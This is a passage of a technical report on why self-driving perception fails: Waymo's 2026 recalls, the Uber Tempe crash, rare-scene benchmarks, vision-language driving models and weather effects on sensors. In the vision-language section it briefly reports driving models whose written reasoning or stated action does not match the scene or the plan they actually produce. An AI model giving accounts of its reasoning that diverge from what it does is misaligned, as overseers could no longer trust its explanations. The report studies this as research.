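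*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more events between 1 October and 6 November in which cars entered closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (new recall report 26E086, quoted by Wilkins). Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed with cones.

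The day after that, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo car briefly pulled onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. The scene fits the definition of a natural adversarial example fairly well, because a person who was new to it still acted safely.

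Nobody has published how the Waymo car's software interpreted the roadblock. The car's attempt to overtake suggests that the software had detected the police car but treated it as a slow vehicle in the way, which would be a failure to understand the scene. The same mistake could also occur if the software recognised a police car with its lights on but the planner had no rule for one that weaves.

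California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. As of 30 November, keeping the cars off freeways was the only remedy in place.

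Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits the quote to the DMV but links to Waymo's recall report, so it is unclear who wrote it. The description again combines a fault in recognition with a fault in action.

Waymo attributes the autumn entries to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), while the DMV calls them recurring. These descriptions can both be true, because lane closures happen every night on American freeways, but crews set each one out a little differently, and some layouts may be scarce in Waymo's training data. Koopman similarly distinguishes what is rare in the world from what is rare in the data.

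The record doesn't show how much the June remedy achieved. Waymo counted 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger by then and may have driven many more freeway miles, in which case the rate per mile fell. Or the software may have learned to handle closures like those of the spring and then encountered different kinds. Waymo would have to publish how many closures its cars passed correctly for anyone else to tell which explanation is right.

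The entries also came in clusters, like the two collisions with the pickup. All 13 spring entries happened on three days. Independent lapses would probably have been more spread out, so it is more likely that a few layouts each caused several entries. A count of incidents therefore overstates how many different scenes the software failed to handle. The clustering also shows how quickly one such scene can affect a fleet.

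### Losing sight of an officer

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Waymo, a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

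The car had evidently detected the officer and understood the signal, since it obeyed. It seems to have failed to keep the instruction in force. An officer hidden behind a bus is still in charge of the junction, and a driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting. A system that works out the right of way only from what its sensors currently show could lose the instruction once the officer is out of view. That would be a failure to understand the scene over time, although Waymo hasn't described the mechanism. The school-bus recall of 2025 is similar in that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and set off again too early.

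Hogan argues that such cases are hard because driving is partly a social activity. When the lights fail or a tree blocks the road, people improvise an order and others go along with it. Hogan thinks cars will have to meet these situations one at a time and will improve "recall by recall". Cars may improve this way in the officer case, but the freeway closures are a reason for doubt, because Waymo already had a recall, a software remedy and at least three months of freeway driving behind it when the November ban came.

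### What the injury figures add

These cases come from Waymo's fleet. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Rivers also cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

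The 82% figure covers injury crashes of every kind, including any that began with a strange scene. So over those miles and on those roads, rare scenes clearly didn't hurt enough people to cancel out the benefits of a driver that never gets drunk, tired or distracted, despite what a pessimist might infer from the recalls.

The figure is much less informative about rare scenes. The 13 spring freeway entries, the 16 collisions with barriers and the two collisions with the towed pickup injured nobody, so none counts as an injury crash. The autumn entries came after the period the figure covers. A car that drives at speed past a road crew and hits no one doesn't change the figure, but the DMV acted on that kind of event.

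An average also changes little when a rare kind of crash becomes more common. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had 180, an 82% reduction. If rare scenes caused ten of those 180 and that number doubled to 20, the total would be 190 and the reduction would still be 81%. But the added risk might fall on a small group, such as construction workers, and matter a great deal to them.

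The average also covers only the driving that Waymo chose to do. Keeping cars off flood-prone roads in bad weather, or off freeways altogether, removes hard cases from both the miles and the crashes. This is a legitimate way to make a service safer, but it means a low injury rate can't show that the software would cope with the scenes the cars now avoid.

### Cases and failed stages

In the table, "probably" marks a stage inferred from how the car behaved, without a direct account of what its software detected or predicted.

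| Case | What was unusual | Failed stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, Tesla (2021) | A yellow disc low in the sky | Probably classification | Not known |
| Truck carrying traffic lights, Tesla (2021) | Real traffic lights as cargo | Probably understanding of the scene | Not known |
| Flag, Tesla | Red text that resembled a stoplight | Probably classification | Not known |
| Towed pickup, Waymo (December 2023) | It faced backwards and sat at an angle to the tow truck | Prediction | Software update |
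| Utility pole, Waymo (May 2024) | It stood within the road, with no hard edge on the map | Classification: damage score too low; gap in the map | Software and map update |
| Chains and gates, Waymo (2022–2024) | Barriers across the car's path | Detection, classification or choice of action | Software update |
| Flooded road, Waymo (April 2026) | Possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road | Choice of action | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development in May 2026 |
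| Phoenix ramp closures, Waymo (April 2026) | Temporary signs closing a ramp | Detection or classification | Restrictions, then software update in June |
| Bay Area lane closures, Waymo (May 2026) | Gaps between cones that a car could fit through | Understanding of the scene, choice of action or both | Restrictions, then software update in June |
| Closed freeway lanes, Waymo (October–November 2026) | Lanes closed to traffic, some marked with cones | Recognition and choice of action | No freeway driving; final remedy in development on 30 November |
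| Rolling roadblock, Waymo (November 2026) | Police weaving across lanes to hold traffic back | Probably understanding of the scene | No freeway driving |
| Officer directing traffic, Waymo (recall of November 2026) | Something hid the officer after the car had followed directions | Probably understanding of the scene | Software update |

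## Why do unfamiliar objects and arrangements mislead trained perception?

Waymo's recall reports describe what its cars got wrong but seldom explain why the software misread the scene. Research on trained models offers several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same mistake.

### Cues that usually accompany an object

Training adjusts a network until its labels match the ones people gave, and the network can use any pattern that improves the match. If nearly every yellow thing in the training images is a road sign, the network can reduce its error by treating yellow as evidence of a sign. This does no harm until the car meets something yellow that isn't a sign. Koopman describes a system that had never seen yellow raincoats and so took anything yellow for a road sign. His own team found this type of failure in the early perception system that had trouble detecting people in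 bright yellow clothing. The person's shape was still in the image, but the colour made the system less likely to detect a person.

Classifiers made similar errors on the photo test sets described earlier. For example, one recognised a shovel by the snow around it. Amos-Binks and colleagues also mention accidents in which perception systems mistook concrete barriers for the horizon, though they don't say which visual feature caused the mistake.

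Planners can also rely on accompanying cues. One of the strongest is the car's own recent motion, because a car that has been standing still will usually be standing still a moment later. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of nuScenes, a widely used driving data set, in which simply extending the car's past movement scored well without any camera images. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this cue can cause a failure at a green light. Its model states an action in words and then plans a path. After the car had been standing still, an early version stated that it would accelerate but planned almost no movement. Apparently, it read the light correctly, but the motion history outweighed the light when it planned the path.

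Developers can weaken a link like this by adding counterexamples, such as pictures of people in yellow raincoats. But they have to discover the link first, and it may not show up in any test that resembles the training data.

### A fixed list of labels

A detector with a fixed list of categories must either give an unlisted object one of its known labels or treat it as background. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured how often detectors miss such objects. Its 1,500 real street scenes from Germany, Singapore and China contain 5,937 marked objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers, traffic cones and barriers. Each object had to block the car's possible path or be about to, and had to either belong to a class that common driving data sets leave out or be an unusual example of a class they include. More than 90% came from left-out classes.

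Most of the scenes came from a collection of one million. Software grouped the lidar points into separate objects, then removed buildings, plants and other background, along with anything an ordinary detector recognised. This ruled out nearly 90% of the scenes. People checked the rest and kept 1,057, or about 0.1% of the million.

CODA's score is average recall, the share of marked objects that a detector's boxes cover, averaged over looser and stricter definitions of a match. The detector Cascade R-CNN scored 51.6% on ordinary scenes from the data set it was trained on and 8.3% on CODA. The best detector scored 12.8% on CODA. These results are from 2022 and the detectors are now old, but the breakdown is still informative. Cascade R-CNN scored only 27.2% even on CODA's unusual examples of familiar classes, so missing labels explain only part of the loss.

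Detectors trained on the longest list of labels were best at finding objects from left-out classes. A box counted as a find even if its label was wrong, so a longer list gave a detector more ways to notice an object without identifying it. A detector designed to use an "unknown" label found only 3.4% of these objects, while an ordinary detector with the longer list found 9.7%. The two had different training data, though, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

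Li and colleagues also tested their own lidar-based search as a detector. In the German scenes, it found 44.9% of the large unusual objects under the stricter of two definitions of a match, while a standard camera detector found 8.3%. Under the looser definition, the search found 63.9% and the camera detector 28.8%. The search can group lidar points without identifying the object, which is a good reason to keep such a method alongside a trained detector.

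### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Many classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities always add to 1, so nothing is left over for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%.

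The network's last layer computes raw scores by multiplying features by fixed weights, so doubling every feature roughly doubles the differences between scores. An unfamiliar object with one very strong misleading feature, such as a large area of bright yellow, can get a higher "road sign" probability than a real sign. Many detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low, but a strong misleading feature can still raise one of them.

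Networks are not reliably unsure about unfamiliar objects, so low confidence is not enough to find them. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) lists results for flagging low-confidence pixels in images of small obstacles on the road. To catch 95% of the pixels that belonged to unknown objects, the method also had to flag 44.8% of the ordinary pixels, because the network was more confident about some of the unknown pixels than about nearly half of the ordinary ones.

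Overconfidence also undermines remote assistance, because nothing prompts a car to request help when it assigns high confidence to a wrong label. Koopman says the car has to detect when it needs help, and calls this a huge technical challenge because machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases.

### Familiar objects with a different meaning

A car can label every object correctly and still misread a scene if it doesn't recognize how the objects relate. In Koopman's stop-sign example, the car detects the same person, pole and sign whether the pole is fixed in the ground or a road worker is holding it. A car that treated the worker's sign as a fixed one would drive into the roadworks as soon as the way ahead looked clear.

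Koopman lists several clues that could distinguish the two scenes, but each can fail. The person may be wearing high-visibility clothing, but a worker might not wear any. Roadworks may be visible, unless they are around a corner. A hand-held pole may rest on the road surface rather than beside the road, but not always. A detailed map would show a permanent sign, but maps contain errors and some cars don't have them. A human driver combines these clues with an understanding of why someone would hold a sign in the road.

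A developer could solve this case by adding "hand-held stop sign" to the list of labels, but Koopman gives several others. A crossing guard's stop paddle means "stay stopped" only when the guard holds it out. The stop sign on a school bus counts only when it is extended. A student may have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. A list of 100 kinds of object allows 4,950 different pairs, and differences in posture, position and who is in charge add more cases.

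A check for unknown objects wouldn't help either, because none of these objects is unknown. Amos-Binks and colleagues conclude that handling rare scenes requires a layer of reasoning on top of object detection.

### How changing labels misled Uber's test car

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test SUV killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the car's data that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car tracked her until the crash, but its software never labelled her a pedestrian.

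The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal based on the object's label. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so its predictions no longer accounted for how the object had been moving.

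| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
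| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software treated her as travelling along the lane like a car or a cyclist. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its predictions put her in front of the SUV. It then planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved further into the lane, so that plan no longer worked.

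The software then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. After that second, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. The safety operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show and looked up about one second before impact.

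The early predictions mattered because the SUV still had room to stop. Its software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. At those limits, a car travelling at about 44 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction at 3.9 seconds, when the SUV was 74 metres away, would have left plenty of room, while one at 2.5 seconds, when it was still more than 45 metres away, would have left barely enough.

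The label "pedestrian" alone might not have led the software to predict a crossing. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and could predict that they would cross only if it kept the same label on them long enough to measure their movement. The NTSB found that the design didn't consider jaywalking pedestrians. The prediction stage treated all unknown objects, including those labeled "other", as stationary.

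Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this assessment itself, on a case it already knew about. Keeping the history is the more general improvement, because it helps with any object whose label keeps changing.

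Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* that an error in one AI component doesn't necessarily affect the whole system. The error in Tempe did affect the whole system because the prediction stage discarded the history, the planner waited and the operator wasn't watching. A detector's error rate alone wouldn't have revealed that combination.

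### How models score on unknown obstacles

In benchmarks for unknown obstacles, a model must mark the pixels that belong to something outside its list of labels. Lost and Found uses small obstacles that researchers placed on roads. Part of Fishyscapes consists of street scenes with objects from the web pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses real photographs, with separate tracks for unusual objects in general and for obstacles on the road.

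As *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) explains, these benchmarks mainly use two scores. Average precision rises when the model ranks unknown pixels above ordinary ones. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels the model flags as unknown when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

Scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan's general track have improved so much that results from 2022 no longer show the limit of the technology. A method from that year had an average precision of 49.10 out of 100 and a false-positive rate of 40.80%. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.59 and a false-positive rate of 2.51%, and lists another method with a false-positive rate of 1.98%.

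The 96.59% score is measured over pixels, so large objects count for more than small ones, and it isn't the share of unknown objects a car would notice. Scores for whole objects are lower. The vision-language method from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* has an F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, of 48.7 out of 100 on the general track and 70.1 on the obstacle track. The standard scoring also ignores pixels outside the road and sidewalk. A false-positive rate of 2.51% is still high for a car. If the road fills 400,000 pixels of an image, about 10,000 ordinary pixels would be flagged, equivalent to a 100-by-100 patch.

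False alarms are an even bigger problem in lidar data because so few points belong to unknown objects. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), the test portion of STU, a lidar benchmark, contains 1,960 scans with about 193.9 million points, of which 87,499, or about one in 2,200, belong to unknown objects. A method that caught 95% of these points with a false-positive rate of only 1% would flag about 23 ordinary points for every unknown point it caught.

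### How models score on Waymo's rare scenes

Waymo's long-tail driving dataset, WOD-E2E, tests what a model would do in a rare scene rather than which pixels it marks. It contains 4,021 segments from real driving, in categories such as construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. Xu and colleagues searched the driving logs with hand-written rules and a multimodal language model, and people then checked the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

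For each scene, the model sees camera images, the car's past motion and a rough direction, and plans the next five seconds. Experts have rated three possible paths from 0 to 10, with deductions for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A plan close to one of these paths gets that path's rating, s. Further away, the score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

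Here r is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At about 25 mph or more, the permitted distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres forwards or backwards, and r is based on whichever error is the larger fraction of its limit. A plan 20% beyond the limit keeps 63% of the rating, and one at twice the limit keeps 10%. The benchmark takes the best match among the three paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

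| Method | First published | Uses a language model | Score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Poutine | 2025 | Yes | 7.986 |
| RAP | 2025 | No | 8.043 |
| DriveMA, larger version | 2026 | Yes | 8.079 |
| GGDriver | 2026 | No | 8.110 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | 2026 | Yes | 8.135 |

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best of these results. The gains since 2025 are real but small, and the minimum score of 4 makes an average hard to interpret. A model that turned right when all three rated paths turned left would still get 4 points, so a model could fail completely in 10% of scenes, average about 8.56 in the rest, and score 8.1 overall. The test also doesn't measure what happens after the car starts to follow its plan.

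Scores are lower on the scenes that Waymo singled out as especially challenging. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on these. Construction scenes are among the easiest by this measure, and *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 8.768 on them for its planner. But a high score on construction scenes doesn't show that a planner would stay out of closed freeway lanes like those Waymo's cars entered in 2026, because choosing a good path through the next five seconds of a construction zone is a different task from recognising that the whole road ahead is closed.

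A newer collection, *nuReasoning* (2026), has 20,000 clips of rare scenes. An AI model rated the difficulty of candidate clips, and people reviewed those that scored at least 5 out of 10, accepting about 82%. Only 0.4% of the final clips were rated 9 or 10, and roadworks make up a large share. Like CODA and Waymo's set, it depends on software to find scenes. Cases that this software misreads are less likely to reach a human reviewer, so all three collections probably under-represent the scenes that are hardest for machines to recognise.

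### Do vision-language models supply the missing common sense?

Koopman writes that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly at best. Vision-language models, the main attempt to fix this, learn from large collections of images and text that cover much of what people know about roadworks, police officers and tow trucks.

The best models now reason roughly as well as people do on questions about driving videos. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) compares people's answers with those of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

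| Task | People | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driving reasoning | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Judging risk | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Identifying the key object | 90.1 | 73.5 |
| Understanding motion | 86.7 | 68.9 |
| Tracking objects | 90.1 | 61.2 |
| All questions | 88.5 | 80.1 |

The model is weaker here at perceiving the scene, especially at tracking motion, than at choosing what to do. Koopman's description therefore looks too pessimistic about reasoning, although the high scores may partly reflect the wording of the questions. Seo and Joa cite research in which vision-language models answered driving questions from the text rather than the image.

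CODA-LM, a version of CODA with written questions and answers, shows a similar split. It has about 10,000 images, with text that a language model produced and people checked (*ECCV 2024 W-CODA*, 2025). Models describe the whole scene, explain a marked object and suggest what the car should do, and another language model grades the answers out of 10. In *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026), a driving model trained on an enlarged version of CODA had the best average, 6.16. Qwen3-VL, a small general-purpose model, averaged 5.85 but scored highest on driving suggestions, at 6.08, even though its scene descriptions scored only 4.54. General knowledge may have made up for what it missed in the image, or the grader may have given high scores to safe, generic advice such as slowing down.

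Driving-specific training doesn't always help with such questions. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that the small general-purpose model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 63.52, higher than every specialised driving model tested.

Features from vision-language models can also improve the detection of unknown obstacles. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, they improved the overall ranking of obstacles, raising average precision on the Lost and Found images from 46.0 to 69.5. But the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches nearly all obstacles also rose, from 4.4% to 8.4%.

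The benefit is less clear when the model has to plan a path. Zheng and colleagues trained one model to plan directly and another to output an action, such as "decelerate", before planning. Outputting the action first raised the score on Waymo's set from 7.741 to 7.804 but lowered it on the especially challenging scenes from 7.094 to 6.832. Further training brought larger gains on both scores. Part of that training rewarded plans that matched the action, which raised the match rate from 88.5% to 98.8%. Without that reward, the model could output a right turn as its action and then plan a nearly straight path.

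A driving model's written reasoning may be wrong even when its plan follows that reasoning. Seo and Joa cite a study in which fewer than half of a model's written explanations matched the scene. They tested Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that writes its reasoning before it plans. In a simulator built from real drives, the model passed 243 of 300 scenes without the reasoning and 252 with it, while at-fault collisions fell from 21 to 13. When Seo and Joa trained a controller to adjust how strongly the reasoning influenced each planning step, the model passed 262 scenes and had seven at-fault collisions. The reasoning seems to help, though each scene was run only once and nine extra passes is a small difference. In a separate test that compared plans with recorded drives, removing the reasoning slightly reduced the error, and halving its influence reduced the error more.

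GGDriver is strong evidence that a planner can handle rare scenes without language. It is small and has no language model, yet it scored higher on Waymo's set than every vision-language model in the paper's comparison. It first proposes 64 paths, then checks the full-detail camera image along each one before ranking them. Sun and colleagues measured a gain of 0.33 points over a similar planner that uses a compressed summary of the scene. Such a summary can easily lose a pedestrian 40 metres away, who takes up only a small part of the image. In these tests, the second check of the image helped more than adding a stated action did in DriveMA, although the two experiments started from different models.

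Delay is another obstacle. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a parking lot at low speed. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. Each model had up to three attempts. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. Finishing at all is impressive for a model that wasn't built for driving, but the test shows how far strong reasoning is from reliable control of a moving car.

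Specialised models can have long gaps between decisions too. In Seo and Joa's simulator tests, Alpamayo made a new plan only every 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 34 metres. *AD-EE* (2025) is meant to reduce delay by letting a vision-language model stop before the image has passed through all its layers. A slow model could still be useful at a flooded road or a closed ramp, where the car can stop and wait for an answer, but in Tempe the software first predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

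## How do weather and light cause perception failures?

The models in those tests mostly misread clear sensor data. Weather and light can also degrade the data before any model receives it. Fog weakens a lidar's signal, and a low sun can wash out a camera image. Bad weather also changes the scene itself. Snow covers lane markings and people wear raincoats, which can mislead a car even when its sensors are working perfectly.

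A perception failure in bad weather or light is a natural adversarial example only if a person could still read the scene. Glare that blinds a camera fits this definition when a driver using a sun visor can still see the road. Fog thick enough to hide a stopped truck from human drivers does not, and any driver should slow down in it.

### How fog weakens each signal

A lidar measures the light that returns from an object. For a surface wide enough to fill the beam, the strength of the return follows

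P(R) ∝ exp(−2aR) / R²

Here R is the distance to the object and a is the fog's attenuation coefficient, which describes how quickly fog removes light from the beam. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back. The R² also applies in clear air, since reflected light spreads out as it travels.

The coefficient a depends on the visibility. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving data set with three densities of fog, defines visibility in the standard way, as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Contrast falls with distance R as exp(−aR), so a equals ln(20) divided by the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a is about 0.03 per metre.

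At 50 metres in this fog, a lidar return has exp(−2 × 0.03 × 50) = exp(−3), or about 5%, of its clear-air strength. The R² term cancels because the distance is the same in both cases. Light from the object crosses the fog only once to reach a camera, so the object keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast.

Fog lowers contrast because it removes some of the object's light and adds its own. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a dark jacket might have a value of 50, the road behind it 150 and the fog 200. At 50 metres, the camera records 22% of each object's own brightness plus 78% of the fog's. The jacket's value becomes about 167 and the road's 189, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 22. The person is still in the image, but much fainter than in a detector's clear-weather training images.

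A lidar can register returns of very different strengths, so 5% of a strong return may be enough. It fails when the return drops below the weakest signal it can separate from noise. The 5% and the 22% therefore don't show that cameras cope better than lidar. The table applies the formula to the three densities in *FogDrive*. The last column assumes a lidar that can barely detect a certain object at 200 metres in clear air.

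| Visibility | a, per metre | Lidar return at 50 m | Camera contrast at 50 m | Lidar's range for the same object |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 17% | 41% | 64 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 5% | 22% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.25% | 5% | 31 m |

Even the lightest of these fogs removes about two thirds of the lidar's range. Uber's test car in Tempe needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 44 mph under its software's braking limits. With that stopping distance, a car that relied on this lidar would stop about six metres short of the object in the middle row's fog and would hit it in the bottom row's. Driving more slowly would prevent the collision, provided the software can estimate the lidar's range in the fog.

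Fog has very little effect on radar. Car radars commonly use waves about four millimetres long, and a fog droplet, typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, is too small to scatter them much. *FogDrive* therefore adds fog to its camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged. According to its documentation, simulated radar fog would add an artefact rather than "reproduce a real failure mode".

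### Backscatter: when the fog looks like an object

Fog also scatters some of the laser light straight back to the sensor. Each droplet reflects very little, but there are many of them, and the R² loss that weakens distant returns is small for the closest ones. The lidar may then record a point in empty air a few metres ahead.

*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) introduced a widely used way to compute this. For each point in a real lidar scan from clear weather, the method calculates how strong the object's return would be in fog and how strong the fog's own return would be. According to *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark of damaged lidar data, if the object's return is stronger, the point stays where it was, with a lower intensity. If the fog's return is stronger, the software moves the point to where the fog reflects most.

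A single pulse can therefore remove a point from the real object and add a phantom point closer to the car. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes the phantom points as a noisy veil that is noticeable at close range and can obscure real objects.

The shape of this veil depends on the surroundings. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) added fog to CARLA, a driving simulator, and placed a car at a road junction. Phantom points appeared mostly in the most open directions, where no nearby wall or vehicle sent back a stronger return. In one scan, they formed a half circle around the car. An arc of points close to the bumper could closely resemble a low barrier.

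Software can filter out sparse, scattered points near the sensor, but a chain across a driveway or dark debris may also produce only a few weak points. A strict filter prevents needless braking but increases the risk of missing such an object. Many lidars can record several returns from one pulse, which helps if the object's weaker return is still above the noise.

### Rain, snow, spray, low sun and darkness

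Raindrops are larger than fog droplets and much further apart. In moderate rain, the water in the air often matters less than the water on surfaces. A drop on a lens bends the light and blurs part of the image. A film of water on the road reflects most of each lidar pulse away from the car, so patches of road return no points. Software that treats missing ground as a hole or a drop-off could misread these patches. Raindrops can be about as large as a radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens radar signals somewhat.

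Snowflakes are big enough to show up as separate, bright points in lidar data, and they hide small parts of a camera image. Snow and ice can also build up over the sensors. A wet layer over a radar is a particular problem because liquid water absorbs and reflects radar waves.

Unlike fog, spray behind a truck has an edge and moves with the traffic. A lidar may record it as a dense cluster of points travelling at 60 mph, which the software could track as a vehicle. Spray also comes and goes within seconds, too quickly for a weather forecast or a rule about rain to help much.

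Low sun and darkness mainly affect cameras. Direct sun can push pixels to their maximum value, so the camera can't distinguish the sun from a traffic light beside it. In darkness, so little light reaches the camera that random noise hides faint objects. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Lidar emits its own light and works well at night, though sunlight adds background noise that can shorten its range by day. Radar works about equally well day and night.

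| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range; phantom points | Almost unaffected |
| Rain | Drops on the lens; blur | Some false points; wet road returns few points | Somewhat weaker in heavy rain |
| Snow | Flakes hide parts of the image; covered lens | False points; covered sensor | Little effect from dry flakes; wet snow on the cover can block it |
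| Spray | Hides the vehicle ahead | Moving clusters of false points | Usually a small effect |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels and flare | Somewhat shorter range | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Noise and motion blur | Unaffected or slightly better | Unaffected |

A car can counteract some of these conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, limits reduced visibility to conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear". According to a footnote, wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with light shining into a camera. This definition is sensible, though a car may be able to clear rain from a camera behind a wiper but not from one on its side.

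### Indirect effects

Snow that hides lane markings causes problems even when a car's sensors detect the snow perfectly. Human drivers follow the tracks of earlier cars, which may straddle two marked lanes. A self-driving car that uses a map to locate its lane precisely could stay in that lane and conflict with the surrounding traffic. Ploughed snow also narrows the road and can force pedestrians off the pavement and into traffic.

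At night, wet roads reflect headlights, brake lights and traffic signals, so a camera may record a second red light below the real one. People recognise a reflection from its position and the way it stretches along the road, but a detector has to learn these cues from examples.

Weather also changes what people wear and carry, and how they behave. An umbrella hides the head and shoulders, which are useful cues for detecting a person, and someone hurrying out of the rain may cross where they would otherwise have waited. Koopman's team had trouble with yellow clothing, which shows how a gap in the weather data can cause a system to miss people even on a clear day.

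These problems need different remedies than a weak signal does. More training images of snowy streets should help a car interpret the tracks, but training cannot recover a lidar return that never rose above the noise. A car may also make a bad decision despite a good signal, as when a Waymo car detected floodwater and drove on slowly.

### Software-added weather and real bad weather

Researchers measure the effect of weather either by recording in it or by adding it to clear recordings with software. Adding it with software makes controlled comparisons easy. *FogDrive* provides each frame in a clear version and at three fog densities. If a detector finds a cyclist in the clear version but misses the cyclist at 50 metres' visibility, only the fog has changed.

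As the fog thickened in the CARLA experiment, the area covered by lidar points shrank from most of the junction to a small circle around the car, and detection range and accuracy fell. This matches the formula, which is expected because the experiment used the formula to produce the fog. Added fog also worsened the performance of the camera detector that Kuzucu and colleagues tested.

Several of these tests also share a method. *Robo3D*, *FogDrive* and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* all build on the 2021 lidar simulation, and the CARLA study uses the same backscatter constant as the data efficiency study. An error in the shared model would affect all four, so agreement among them about which detector performs best in fog would be weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experiments.

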